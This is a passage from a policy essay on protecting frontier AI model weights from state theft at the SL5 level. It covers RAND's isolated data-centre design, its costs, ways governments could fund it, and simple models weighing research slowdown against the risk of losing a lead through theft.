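The design divides the system into sections with tightly controlled paths between them. Breaking into the section that receives requests shouldn't give an attacker access to the section that holds the weights. Some paths are data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. An optical cable, for example, can have a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An intruder who sends a command through an inbound diode can't get a reply back through it. The model's answers still have to leave by another path, so the operator also has to control what that path carries and how fast.

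RAND's design also relies on formal verification, a mathematical proof that a component meets its specification for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing tries only some. It uses these proofs for the rules that govern data moving between sections and for other critical parts. A proof can't help if the specification is wrong or if an attacker uses something the specification left out, such as radio emissions.

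Proving software correct is expensive, so the parts to be proved have to be small. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core with about 9,000 lines of code. Its proof took roughly 20 person-years, including building the tools. At that rate and $500,000 per person-year, proving a million lines would cost about $1.1 billion, and large AI companies can have up to billions of lines. AI may make proofs much cheaper, but for now the design has to leave out almost everything a data centre doesn't need.

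*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), which seems to be an earlier stage of the same work, sets out the main choices and compares the data centre to a factory. The last column gives the likely price of each choice.

| Topic | Choice | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Intermittent, with delays | Constant service |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | Quick updates and online tools |
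| Design | Custom and special-purpose | Cheap standard equipment |
| Deliveries | Restricted physical inputs | Fast repairs |
| Staff | As few as possible on site | Hands-on maintenance |

Comer and Young see limited benefit in adding controls to a general-purpose data centre. Their approach also helps explain why RAND doubted in 2024 that SL5 was possible but said two years later that proven technologies are enough. The new design does much less, and RAND says its limits make it unsuitable for general use. RAND recommends it for national security, emergencies and pilot projects. The claim about proven technologies is plausible for a facility this restricted, but it will remain untested until someone builds one.

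The developer saves money because it doesn't have to secure its whole research operation to SL5, and researchers elsewhere can work much as before. But the model has to be trained at a less secure site first. Suppose it spends four months in training and a year in use, and a state has a 2 percent chance per month of stealing it from an ordinary site and a 0.2 percent chance per month of stealing it from a secure one.

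| Where the model is | Chance of theft over 16 months |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sites throughout | 28% |
| Ordinary site for training, then secure data centre | 10% |
| Secure sites throughout | 3% |

The middle row assumes that the developer deletes every other copy after the move. If researchers keep a copy to study, or the developer keeps one to serve the public, most of the benefit disappears. The design therefore suits a model that a government or a few trusted users need, but does little for one that earns money from millions of customers.

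### Preparing SL5 without using it

A country could also develop the chips, software and buildings for SL5 and leave the restrictions off until it needs them. Nevo calls this optionality and says that preparing doesn't by itself slow AI progress. Government agencies could later use the tools on models they receive from companies, or the companies could use the tools themselves.

Preparing full security but waiting to use it until it is needed postpones the slowdown but saves little money, because the developer would still pay for most of the equipment. If full security slowed research by 15 percent for three years, the developer would lose 5.4 months of research. If there were a one in three chance of needing it, and only in the third year, the expected loss would be about 0.6 months. Some engineers would also spend their time on preparation instead of research.

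The harder problem is deciding when to switch on the stronger security. A company in a race will always have a commercial reason to wait another month, and a theft before the switch can't be undone. Companies or the government could agree on a trigger in advance, such as a test result showing that a model can automate research. By then, though, the developer would already have trained that model under weaker security.

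An unused option also needs upkeep. Operators replace their chips every few years, and staff who never practise the procedures will forget them. A developer that prepared in 2028 and did nothing more might find in 2031 that it needed much longer than six months to put SL5 in place.

The timetable in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of the work comes before the switch. The paper estimates that private investment could bring developers to SL3 in about a year and to SL4 in two to three years, but that SL5 would take at least five years and active government help. Nevo, one of its senior authors, gave a shorter estimate, but only for having the tools ready.

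### Sharing the engineering

Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to fund open designs for interfaces that let staff use and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it. He suggests worked examples for different chips and types of model, so that smaller developers don't have to start from nothing. Companies such as Pattern Labs and Anthropic have begun to publish some of this work, including principles for using confidential computing to protect customers' data and model weights.

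In the earlier cost example, one developer might spend $1.5 billion rewriting its software for SL5, so five developers working separately would spend $7.5 billion. If they could share half the work, the total would fall by 40 percent, to $4.5 billion. Brundage warns against overestimating how similar companies' systems are, so half may be too optimistic.

Some shared technology is improving without public money. In 2025 Brundage wrote that confidential computing couldn't yet handle production-size models, but the 2026 tests on Nvidia's Blackwell chips showed fairly small losses with good configuration. An industry survey reported by VentureBeat found that 18 percent of organisations already used confidential computing in production and 57 percent were testing it. Wide adoption should lower the price, but it is weak evidence that the technology would stop a state attacker.

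Sharing also creates a risk. If five developers rely on the same faulty component, an attacker who finds the flaw can use it against all of them. The developers could reduce that risk by maintaining two independent versions, but they would lose part of the saving.

Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts to rank possible projects by cost-effectiveness, and a curated collection of trustworthy security tools and guidance came first. A small team could run it, but it would probably help more against criminals than against states, because a company can't get the measures that make SL5 expensive by downloading tools and guidance.

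### Why companies spend too little

A company that loses its weights bears only part of the harm. Nevo gives the example of an adversary that plants back doors in an AI system for use in a future war, which does the company no harm in peacetime. Brundage adds that the public may never hear about a breach, in which case the company's reputation doesn't suffer either.

Suppose SL5 costs a company $5 billion and lowers the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. A theft would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion. The security is worth $20 billion to society but only $2 billion to the company, so the company doesn't buy it. Economists call the harm to others an externality. In this example, a public contribution of a little over $3 billion would be enough to change the company's decision.

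*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer may have even less reason to invest in security if it believes its competitors aren't doing so.

They also give the opposing argument that developers already want to protect their intellectual property and have the money and expertise to do it. This argument is good for ordinary security but much weaker for SL5, where the extra protection is mostly against an attacker whose success would hurt the country more than the company.

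### Who could pay

| Remedy | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy or tax credit | Taxpayers | May pay for things companies would have bought anyway |
| Government-owned site run by contractors | Mostly taxpayers | The government controls access |
| Conditions on land, power or contracts | Companies, in exchange for something they want | Companies can decline |
| Binding rules | Companies and their customers | Heavy burden, especially on small companies |
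| Voluntary agreement | Companies that join | Little reason to join or comply |

A subsidy addresses the externality directly, but officials would have to guess what a company would have spent without it. Gekker and colleagues suggest tax incentives for security spending and making government purchases conditional on a verified security level. Paying for verified results would be safer than paying for equipment, although verifying SL5 is still an unsolved problem.

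For the largest facilities, Nevo prefers government ownership with private operators, as at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. These sites already protect nuclear material and secrets, so they have guards and procedures that a company would need years to develop. But the precedent also includes the long shutdown of one of these laboratories, Los Alamos, in 2004.

IFP proposes a way to pay for security without spending much public money. The federal government would create "Special Compute Zones" for AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, with faster permits and help in financing power plants. In return, developers would have to commit to strong security. Electricity costs only about 5 percent as much as the hardware it runs, according to IFP, but new supply can take years to get, and developers earn nothing from chips they can't power.

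Faster permits could be valuable enough for developers to accept SL5 requirements in return. The Carnegie estimates imply that a year's delay costs a one-gigawatt campus about $5.5 billion. A permit that saved a year would more than cover the one-off cost of SL5 in the low case, and half of it in the high case. The government would need something it could withdraw later, because a developer has less reason to keep its promises once the site is running. Developers could also refuse the offer and build on private land or abroad.

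Security conditions in government contracts are similarly limited because they bind only companies that want the contract. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos will run AI services for intelligence and defence agencies in data centres accredited as SCIFs. The government evidently buys AI services run in very secure buildings, but SCIF accreditation isn't the same as SL5, and securing a government copy of a model doesn't protect the developer's other copies.

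Binding rules are the only remedy in the table that would stop American developers from gaining an advantage over each other by neglecting security. Mitch and colleagues compared four approaches, drawing on 17 interviews and existing security rules for industries such as nuclear power. They rated legally enforced standards best for security and compliance, but worst for the burden on industry. Their version includes inspections, government attempts to break in, and penalties up to suspension of operations. It is the only one of their three formal schemes explicitly meant to protect against states.

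The burden would be proportionally heavier for smaller sites. A $1.5 billion software bill adds about 3 percent to the cost of a $44 billion campus, but 34 percent to the cost of a site a tenth the size. Mitch and colleagues would scale the requirements to risk, which should exempt most small companies. Scaling wouldn't help a small developer that trained a very dangerous model, and a national rule would still put American companies at a disadvantage to foreign rivals.

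Mitch and colleagues rated self-regulation with voluntary government help lowest for security and compliance. They rated an industry certificate slightly higher, because companies might want to avoid the embarrassment of failing to earn one.

If private investment really can reach SL4, governments could reasonably require that level from developers of the most dangerous models and use public money for most of the step to SL5. Taxpayers would then pay mainly for the part that protects them, and companies would remain responsible for defences they should arguably have anyway.

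The government could also try to deter theft. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national deterrence strategy as the top priority. Credible threats could reduce the number of attacks without making researchers wait for approvals. But they don't work on a state that expects never to be caught, and the theft of files is easy to miss.

### What governments have done

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. In July 2026, NIST responded with a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and recommends basic protections, but covers only the computing environment and leaves the site, building, supply chain and staff to other work. It mentions in one sentence that some high-security sites can limit the rate of data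 going in and out, but gives no figure.

Comments on the draft closed on 25 September, and NIST doesn't seem to have published a final version since. Following the draft is voluntary for companies. The law firm note *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* says it could later be written into government contracts, as earlier NIST publications were. Guo and Tomlinson describe their work as a foundation for future guidelines, so even a final version wouldn't be a standard for stopping a state attacker.

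Other parts of this work are further along outside the government. The agenda for a July workshop (NIST, 2026) lists talks on the SL5 Task Force's draft, a RAND standard for SL3, a data centre framework from CAISI, and adapting the SCIF rules to AI. Combining these into a single set of requirements would help developers.

Funding and legal requirements have advanced more slowly. President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure attached security requirements to data centres on federal land, but IFP considered those requirements insufficient. President Trump revoked the order that July. Gekker and colleagues cite a proposed section of the 2026 defence bill on security requirements for AI that the Pentagon buys. Congress passed a version of that section in December 2025, but it doesn't set a general security level for frontier developers.

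Oak Ridge National Laboratory has set up an institute for data centre research. According to ExecutiveGov's *ORNL Establishes Next Generation Data Centers Institute to Tackle AI Energy Demands*, cybersecurity is one of its six research areas, and most of the others concern energy. No public budget line for an SL5 pilot seems to have followed the June 2026 presidential memorandum.

### Capture, control and delay

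Public money for security would also create an industry that depends on that money. Gekker and colleagues disclose that three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from their recommendations. They had independent reviewers check for bias. The few people who understand this subject mostly work for developers, security companies or the organisations that advise them, so some conflict of interest is hard to avoid. Large developers could also favour rules that their smaller competitors can't afford. Publishing the reasons for each requirement would make both problems easier to spot.

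Government help could also turn into government control. An agency that owns the building, vets the staff and guards the doors can decide who uses the model. The government owned none of Anthropic's facilities when it issued the June order that cut off the company's foreign employees. A sealed site would also be harder for outside safety researchers or journalists to examine. Gekker and colleagues propose independent audits, perhaps through a joint board, so that neither side dominates. This might work for budgets and standards, but it is less reassuring in an emergency because the government would control the guards.

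The help may come too late. RAND wrote in 2024 that investment had to start immediately, and a five-year programme started now would end well after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. Gekker and colleagues also say that such partnerships need commitments that last through changes of government, which no administration can guarantee.

Some help could arrive sooner, because agencies can share intelligence about attackers, vet a small number of staff and test developers' defences without building anything. Governments can also influence chips that are still being designed. Brundage suggests that they commit to considering confidential computing features when they award future contracts, which would cost almost nothing now and give chipmakers a reason to include those features.

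## Does the delay cost more lead than theft would?

The answer depends mostly on how much security reduces the chance of theft, which is the figure with the least evidence behind it. Suppose strict security cuts that chance by 50 percentage points over two years, and a theft would wipe out a six-month lead. On average, the developer then keeps more of its lead with security if the slowdown is below 12.5 percent. This threshold is near the bottom of the earlier 10 to 50 percent range for the slowdown from protecting both weights and insights, so fairly small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result.

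### The break-even slowdown

In the earlier inequality, *s* is the slowdown, *T* the months it lasts, *p* and *q* the chances of theft without and with security, and *L* the months of lead a theft would cost. Rearranged, it gives the largest slowdown worth accepting:

(*p* − *q*) × *L* / *T*.

In this illustrative example, a developer has a 60 percent chance of losing its weights over two years with ordinary security and a 10 percent chance with strict security. A theft would shorten its lead by six months, so strict security saves an average of 0.5 × 6 = 3 months of lead. The break-even slowdown is therefore 3 months out of 24, or 12.5 percent, and if strict security slows development by more than that, the developer loses more lead than it saves. If the thief needs two months to copy the model and get it running, a theft shortens the lead by only four months and the break-even slowdown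 falls to about 8 percent.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input (value in the main example) | Low value | Break-even | High value | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of theft (50 points) | 5 points | 1.3% | 80 points | 20% |
| Lead lost to a theft (6 months) | 2 months | 4.2% | 10 months | 21% |
| Duration (24 months) | 48 months | 6.3% | 12 months | 25% |

Doubling the cut in the chance of theft or the lead at stake doubles the break-even slowdown, and doubling the duration halves it. The cut in the chance of theft affects the answer most because it has the widest range of any input today. RAND's experts couldn't agree whether any defence would seriously hinder a top state, so the cut could be close to zero or very large.

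The duration matters less than it appears to in the table, because a longer period also gives the thief more time to try. If the monthly chances of theft are the same as in the main example, the break-even slowdown is 16 percent over one year and 8 percent over four years.

The lead at stake could later become the most important input. Gekker and colleagues warn that a theft could erase "potentially years" of advantage. If it erased two years, the break-even slowdown in the main example would be 50 percent. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a reason to expect a smaller loss. If developers improve their models mainly by using more computing power on each answer, rather than on training, a thief avoids the training cost but still has to pay for every answer. At the scale of today's leading models, those answers would cost far more than the training.

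### When theft is nearly certain

The simple inequality counts some months twice. A developer that has already lost three months of a six-month lead to slow research has only three left for a thief to take. If the theft comes at the end of the period, the average lead that remains is (1 − *q*) × (*L* − *s* × *T*) with security and (1 − *p*) × *L* without it. Security then pays if

*s* × *T* < *L* × (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

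This correction makes little difference when theft is fairly unlikely but a large difference when it is almost certain. Security cuts the chance of theft by 50 percentage points in every row below.

| Chance of theft without security | With security | Simple break-even | Corrected break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 10% | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| 80% | 30% | 12.5% | 17.9% |
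| 100% | 50% | 12.5% | 25% |

In the last row, a developer without security is sure to end up with no lead. Any security that leaves it some lead and some chance of keeping it is better than no security, even if the defence would fail nine times out of ten.

### Thieves who return and rivals who copy

A rival that steals one model may also steal the next. Suppose a rival works at half the leader's pace and starts six months behind. With no theft, the leader would be 18 months ahead after two years. If the rival steals the newest model after one year and draws level, the leader finishes only six months ahead. If it steals the newest model at the end of the two years, the leader loses the full 18 months, regardless of any earlier thefts.

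Repeated thefts matter because they make it more likely that one comes late, when the lead is largest, not simply because their losses add up. If a late theft would erase 18 months of lead, the simple break-even slowdown rises from 12.5 to 37.5 percent. The chance of theft with security in place also has to cover every attempt during the period.

In reality, the gap between American and Chinese models hasn't grown like this, although Chinese developers have far fewer chips. One possible reason is that a follower learns from the leader, and learns less as the gap closes. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a race between two countries, gives the follower's pace as

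*a* + *δG*,

where *a* is the follower's own research, *G* is the gap and *δ* is the share of the gap it closes each month by copying. Gan chose values to fit a judgement by the group behind *AI 2027* that a leader six months ahead could stop for about 12 months before the follower caught up. For that to be true, roughly 80 percent of the follower's progress must come from copying at first. Nobody has measured this share.

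The next table applies Gan's simpler formula, which assumes constant research speeds, to the main example. The middle column gives the result if the rival always works at the leader's usual pace and copies nothing.

| What happens to a 6-month lead | Lead after 24 months, no copying | With copying |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% slowdown throughout | 3.0 months | 5.1 months |
| Theft at the start | 0 | 5.8 months |
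| Theft after 12 months | 0 | 4.8 months |
| Theft after 24 months | 0 | 0 |

If the rival can copy the leader, the slowdown shortens the lead by 0.9 months rather than 3, because a slower leader gives the rival less to copy. But most thefts also do less lasting damage, because a rival that has caught up has nothing left to copy and starts to fall behind again. Avoiding a 50 percent chance of a theft halfway through preserves only 0.6 months of the final lead, which is less than the slowdown takes away. Avoiding the same chance of a theft at the end preserves about 3 months, which easily justifies the slowdown. If Gan's model is roughly right, the timing of a theft matters at least as much as its likelihood.

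Protecting insights could also reduce copying. By the same formula, if security halved the share of the gap that the follower copies each month, the leader could work up to 40 percent more slowly and still be six months ahead. This is the strongest argument for compartments, but halving the copying is a lot to expect, since compartments do little about published papers, distillation or people who change jobs.

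### When progress speeds itself up

If each model helps to build the next, progress accelerates, but a slowdown still sets the developer back by the same number of calendar months. A developer working at 90 percent of its usual pace goes through the same stages later, so after 20 months it is where it would otherwise have been after 18. A theft also shortens the lead by a limited number of calendar months, so acceleration alone is no reason to expect either the slowdown or the theft to remove more of the lead.

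Acceleration does make a mistake more serious. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay that favours open research with secured weights, points out that if capabilities rise steeply enough, a small lead can "very quickly blow up into an overwhelming advantage". Losing three months could then be disastrous, whether to theft or to the developer's own approvals process. Acceleration could also increase the slowdown if people still have to approve each step, as in the earlier example.

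### Which input each side disputes

The main positions in this debate accept most of the same logic but start from very different numbers.

| Position | Input in dispute | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | *p* and *L* | Theft is close to certain without strict security and would cost most of the lead |
| Sceptics about cost | *s* | State-proof security would slow research too much |
| Sceptics about feasibility | *q* | A top state would get in anyway |
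| Those who would wait for SL5 | *T* | The slowdown is worth accepting only once AI greatly speeds up research |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | The value of a lead | Rivals would sabotage a country that got too far ahead |

### A lead without security

Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *Situational Awareness* that without security, American developers would be giving their lead to China. He grants that strict security would slow them down, but thinks it is clearly better to move at 90 percent of the pace and keep the advantage than to move at full speed and lose all of it to leaks. His argument in effect assumes the bottom row of the earlier table, where theft is certain and almost any security is better than none.

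He also thinks the lead at stake is much longer than six months. He expected American developers to be years ahead if they could keep their methods secret, and judged those methods to be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. He thinks China may be able to build data centres faster than the United States, so a theft that only brought China's models level with American ones could be enough for China to win. In his view, a lead of one or two years would also leave time to make superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) safe, but one or two months would not.

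In 2024 he predicted that American developers would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, and the best American models still seem to be six to eight months ahead of China's. Either the secrets didn't leak, or the leak didn't remove the lead, perhaps because the United States has so many more chips. So a developer with today's security seems to keep at least some of its lead. But the lead might have been much larger without leaks, and he never expected stolen weights to matter much until models could automate research.

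His 10 percent slowdown is also an example rather than an estimate. At that rate a developer loses 2.4 months over two years, which would be worth it in the main example. At 30 percent it loses 7.2 months, more than its whole lead.

In the essay, Aschenbrenner cites a security expert's estimate that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if this were its top priority. This weakens the case for a company acting alone. Reducing the chance of theft to single digits would take something like a government project. Suppose the chance is 80 percent without strict security, 60 percent after a private programme and 5 percent after a government one. On the corrected formula, the private programme is worth a slowdown of up to 12.5 percent and the government one up to about 20 percent.

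### Too costly, or simply useless?

Brundage half-jokingly calls the opposing camp "security doomers", meaning people who think developers can't protect AI systems from the most capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth the effort. Someone could hold either view without the other.

The cost objection is strongest for a company whose best researchers could easily work elsewhere. Even if nobody left, a 50 percent slowdown would set a developer back 12 months over two years. If its lead was six months, even a perfect defence against theft couldn't make up for that delay.

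The other objection is that the defence won't work. An attacker needs only one of many ways in, and the defender has to protect a file that thousands of chips use every day. Organisations also tend to adopt the convenient parts of a demanding standard and treat that as equivalent to meeting all of it. A developer could therefore bear much of the slowdown without getting much of the protection.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40 percent chance that strict security works as well as in the main example, and a 60 percent chance that it does nothing. The expected cut in the chance of theft falls from 50 percentage points to 20, and the break-even slowdown falls from 12.5 percent to 5 percent. If the defence turns out to be useless, the developer may have its model stolen and also have a worse model than it would have had without the delay.

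The usual reply to the objection that security delays research too much is to concentrate on protecting the weights, as Brundage does. If that slowed research by only 5 percent, the delay would be 1.2 months over two years, and security would be worth it if it cut the chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points.

The feasibility objection is harder to answer because little evidence is public, but it is a weaker argument against partial security. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that a developer's security level matters even if the top cyber operations could still succeed. A defence that forces a state to use its best people and tools reduces the number of states that can attack and the number of targets each can attack.

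### Waiting until models do the research

If a theft matters most when it comes late, a developer could adopt the strictest rules only near the end of development. A 30 percent slowdown delays work by 7.2 months over two years, but by only 1.8 months if it lasts for the final six months. If strict security in those six months still avoids a 50 percent chance of losing a six-month lead, it saves an average of 3 months of lead. The measures would then save more time than they lose if applied for six months, but not if applied for two years.

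AI Lab Watch thinks strong security isn't necessary yet, but that developers need SL5 by the time their models are as useful as making every employee ten times faster. It estimates that overall progress would then be only about three times faster, because computing power matters more than labour. If a rival can immediately steal such a model, the developer can't put safety first without being overtaken. AI Lab Watch therefore wants developers to prepare SL5 now, starting with the work that AI is least likely to speed up, and switch it on later.

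Aschenbrenner mainly objects that a late crackdown would be far more disruptive than gradual tightening. A developer that had prepared nothing would have to choose between continuing with a model that China could steal and stopping until the security was ready. On Gan's figures, a leader that is six months ahead could stop for 12 months before the follower caught up. But SL5 would probably take three to five years from today's starting point, so a 12-month pause would be far too short.

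Waiting also does little to protect insights. By the time a model can automate research, its developer will have spent years working out the methods behind it, and a spy could have collected them during that time. The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger for weights than for insights, and it holds only if the preparation happens. IFP recommends that US agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility, which would at least show how long the switch takes.

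### Sabotage instead of secrecy

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that a country could use a large lead in peace. They argue that rivals would feel threatened whether the leader lost control of a superintelligent AI or kept it, because a leader in control might be able to dominate everyone else. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project first, beginning with covert interference in training and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

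If they are right, extra lead stops being useful beyond a certain point. If a country can use only three months of lead before a rival intervenes, it loses at most three useful months to a theft, and the break-even slowdown in the main example falls to about 6 percent.

In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, his commentary on the paper, Hendrycks calls security against top states "a remarkably daunting task." He says it is arguably much less crucial than keeping weights from terrorists and insiders, for which he thinks SL3 or SL4 is enough. Powerful states can deter each other by other means, but they can't reliably deter terrorists. He also expects that protecting sensitive information from superpowers would greatly harm American competitiveness.

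Readers replying to the commentary questioned whether sabotage would deter anyone. A country that launches nuclear weapons can be sure of retaliation, but a cyberattack might stop a data centre for only days or weeks, and the target could have dozens of others. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a cluster is training an ordinary model or nearing superintelligence, so they may strike too late or for no reason.

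Strong security could also make MAIM more dangerous, because the isolation that keeps spies away from the weights keeps saboteurs out too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that stability requires each side to see enough of what the other is doing. SL5 would make that harder unless both sides allowed inspections.

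Hendrycks still defends the idea. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. This seems plausible for an open national attempt to build superintelligence, but less convincing for a company six months ahead, since leads of that size have existed for years without any publicly known sabotage of a frontier model by a rival state. For now, deterrence is a weak reason to treat the current lead as worthless.

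### What the comparison in months leaves out

A theft can do harm unrelated to who is ahead, because the stolen model may spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says stolen weights would pose similar risks to published ones, but potentially without any of the precautions a developer takes before publishing. Aschenbrenner compares this spread to nuclear proliferation, which the United States works hard to prevent even though new nuclear powers would still be far behind it.

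One way to include this harm is to ask how many months of lead a country would give up to avoid it. If the answer is six, a theft in the main example is equivalent to losing 12 months of lead, and the break-even slowdown doubles to 25 percent. A company would probably give up fewer months because it bears less of the harm.

Some people also don't regard a slowdown as a loss. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, told Axios (2026) that delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems involved. But American security measures would slow only American developers, so they would only partly satisfy someone who wants the whole field to slow down.

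Security could help more by making an agreement possible. To check that a country is using its models only as agreed, inspectors would have to monitor every copy, which they couldn't do if someone could secretly copy the weights to another data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping the weights in a small number of places, with security that can stop insiders and that the other side can verify.

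A country can also use its lead to pause its own AI development. In Gan's full model, the leader can pause for up to 12.0 months and stay ahead, or 15.2 months if the follower copies at half the rate. The leader might not choose to pause, though, since it could use the same lead to try to win.

*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* raises the possibility that better security would make both countries race harder, because winning is worth more and losing is worse when the loser can't steal the winner's model. AI Lab Watch's argument suggests the opposite effect, because a leader whose model can't be stolen is freer to slow down.

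Security could make the leader more relaxed and the follower more desperate at the same time. The simple inequality includes neither effect because it treats the rival's pace as fixed. If the rival responded to tighter American security by working 5 percent faster for two years, the leader would lose another 1.2 months of its lead, and the break-even slowdown in the main example would fall from 12.5 to 7.5 percent.
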